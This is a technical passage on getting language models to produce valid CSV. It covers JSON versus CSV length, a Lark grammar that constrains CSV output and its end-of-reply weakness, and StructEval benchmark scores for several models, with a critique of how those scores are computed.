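JSON is longer than CSV because each object repeats the field names. The Oslo row takes 11 characters as CSV and 37 as a JSON object. Asking for each row as a list, such as `["Oslo", "Norway"]`, removes most of the extra length. But the program then has to check that each list has two items, since some APIs can't enforce the length of a list.

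### A small CSV grammar

If the table is too long for JSON, a grammar can restrict the CSV directly. This one, in Lark notation, requires a fixed header and two columns:

    start: "city,country\n" row+
    row: cell "," cell "\n"
    cell: PLAIN | QUOTED
    PLAIN: /[^",\r\n]{1,60}/
    QUOTED: /"([^"\r\n]|""){1,60}"/

The first line fixes the opening of the reply, so the model can't write a preamble or a code fence before the header. `PLAIN` is a cell without commas or quotation marks, and `QUOTED` is one that may contain them. The limit of 60 characters follows OpenAI's advice to put bounds on free text.

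The grammar is weaker at the end. After the last city, "Let me know" is a legal start for another row, since a cell can contain any words. The model would then have to add a comma and a second cell, and the file might end with this:

    Let me know if you need more,thanks!

If the program needs exactly two cities, replacing `row+` with `row row` ends the reply after the second row. Otherwise, restricting the second cell to a fixed list of country names makes such a row very unlikely. JSON rows have a similar weakness, but a closing bracket gives the model a clear way to end the list.

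When neither JSON nor a grammar is available, the program has to check raw CSV itself. It should check the header, the number of rows and fields, and any column with a known type or set of values.

### How well models write CSV

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, tested 12 models on 18 output formats, with 50 requests for CSV and 50 for JSON. These are the scores out of 100 for some of the models:

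| Model | CSV | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.00 | 99.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.00 | 94.06 |
| o1-mini | 99.24 | 92.56 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 93.50 | 68.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.68 | 78.82 |
| Qwen3 4B | 76.44 | 90.96 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.04 | 69.08 |

All six commercial models scored above 98 for CSV, while the six small open models averaged about 78. These scores probably overstate how well the models write CSV. A fifth of each score depends on whether the output parses, and nearly any text parses as CSV. The rest depends on whether the output contains the required elements, which for CSV can mean only a column with the right name. A table with the right header and wrong data could therefore score well.

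*StructEval* also can't show how often models add wrapper text to CSV. Its prompt bans explanations and code fences and tells the model to put the output between two markers. Jiang and colleagues scored only the text between the markers, so a greeting before the first one would not have lowered the score.

There is little evidence on wrapper text in CSV. Researchers have counted fences around JSON and Markdown far more often. Models probably add them to CSV too, but the rates may differ. A parse-rate test for CSV should count the replies whose first line isn't the expected header or whose last line isn't a real record.
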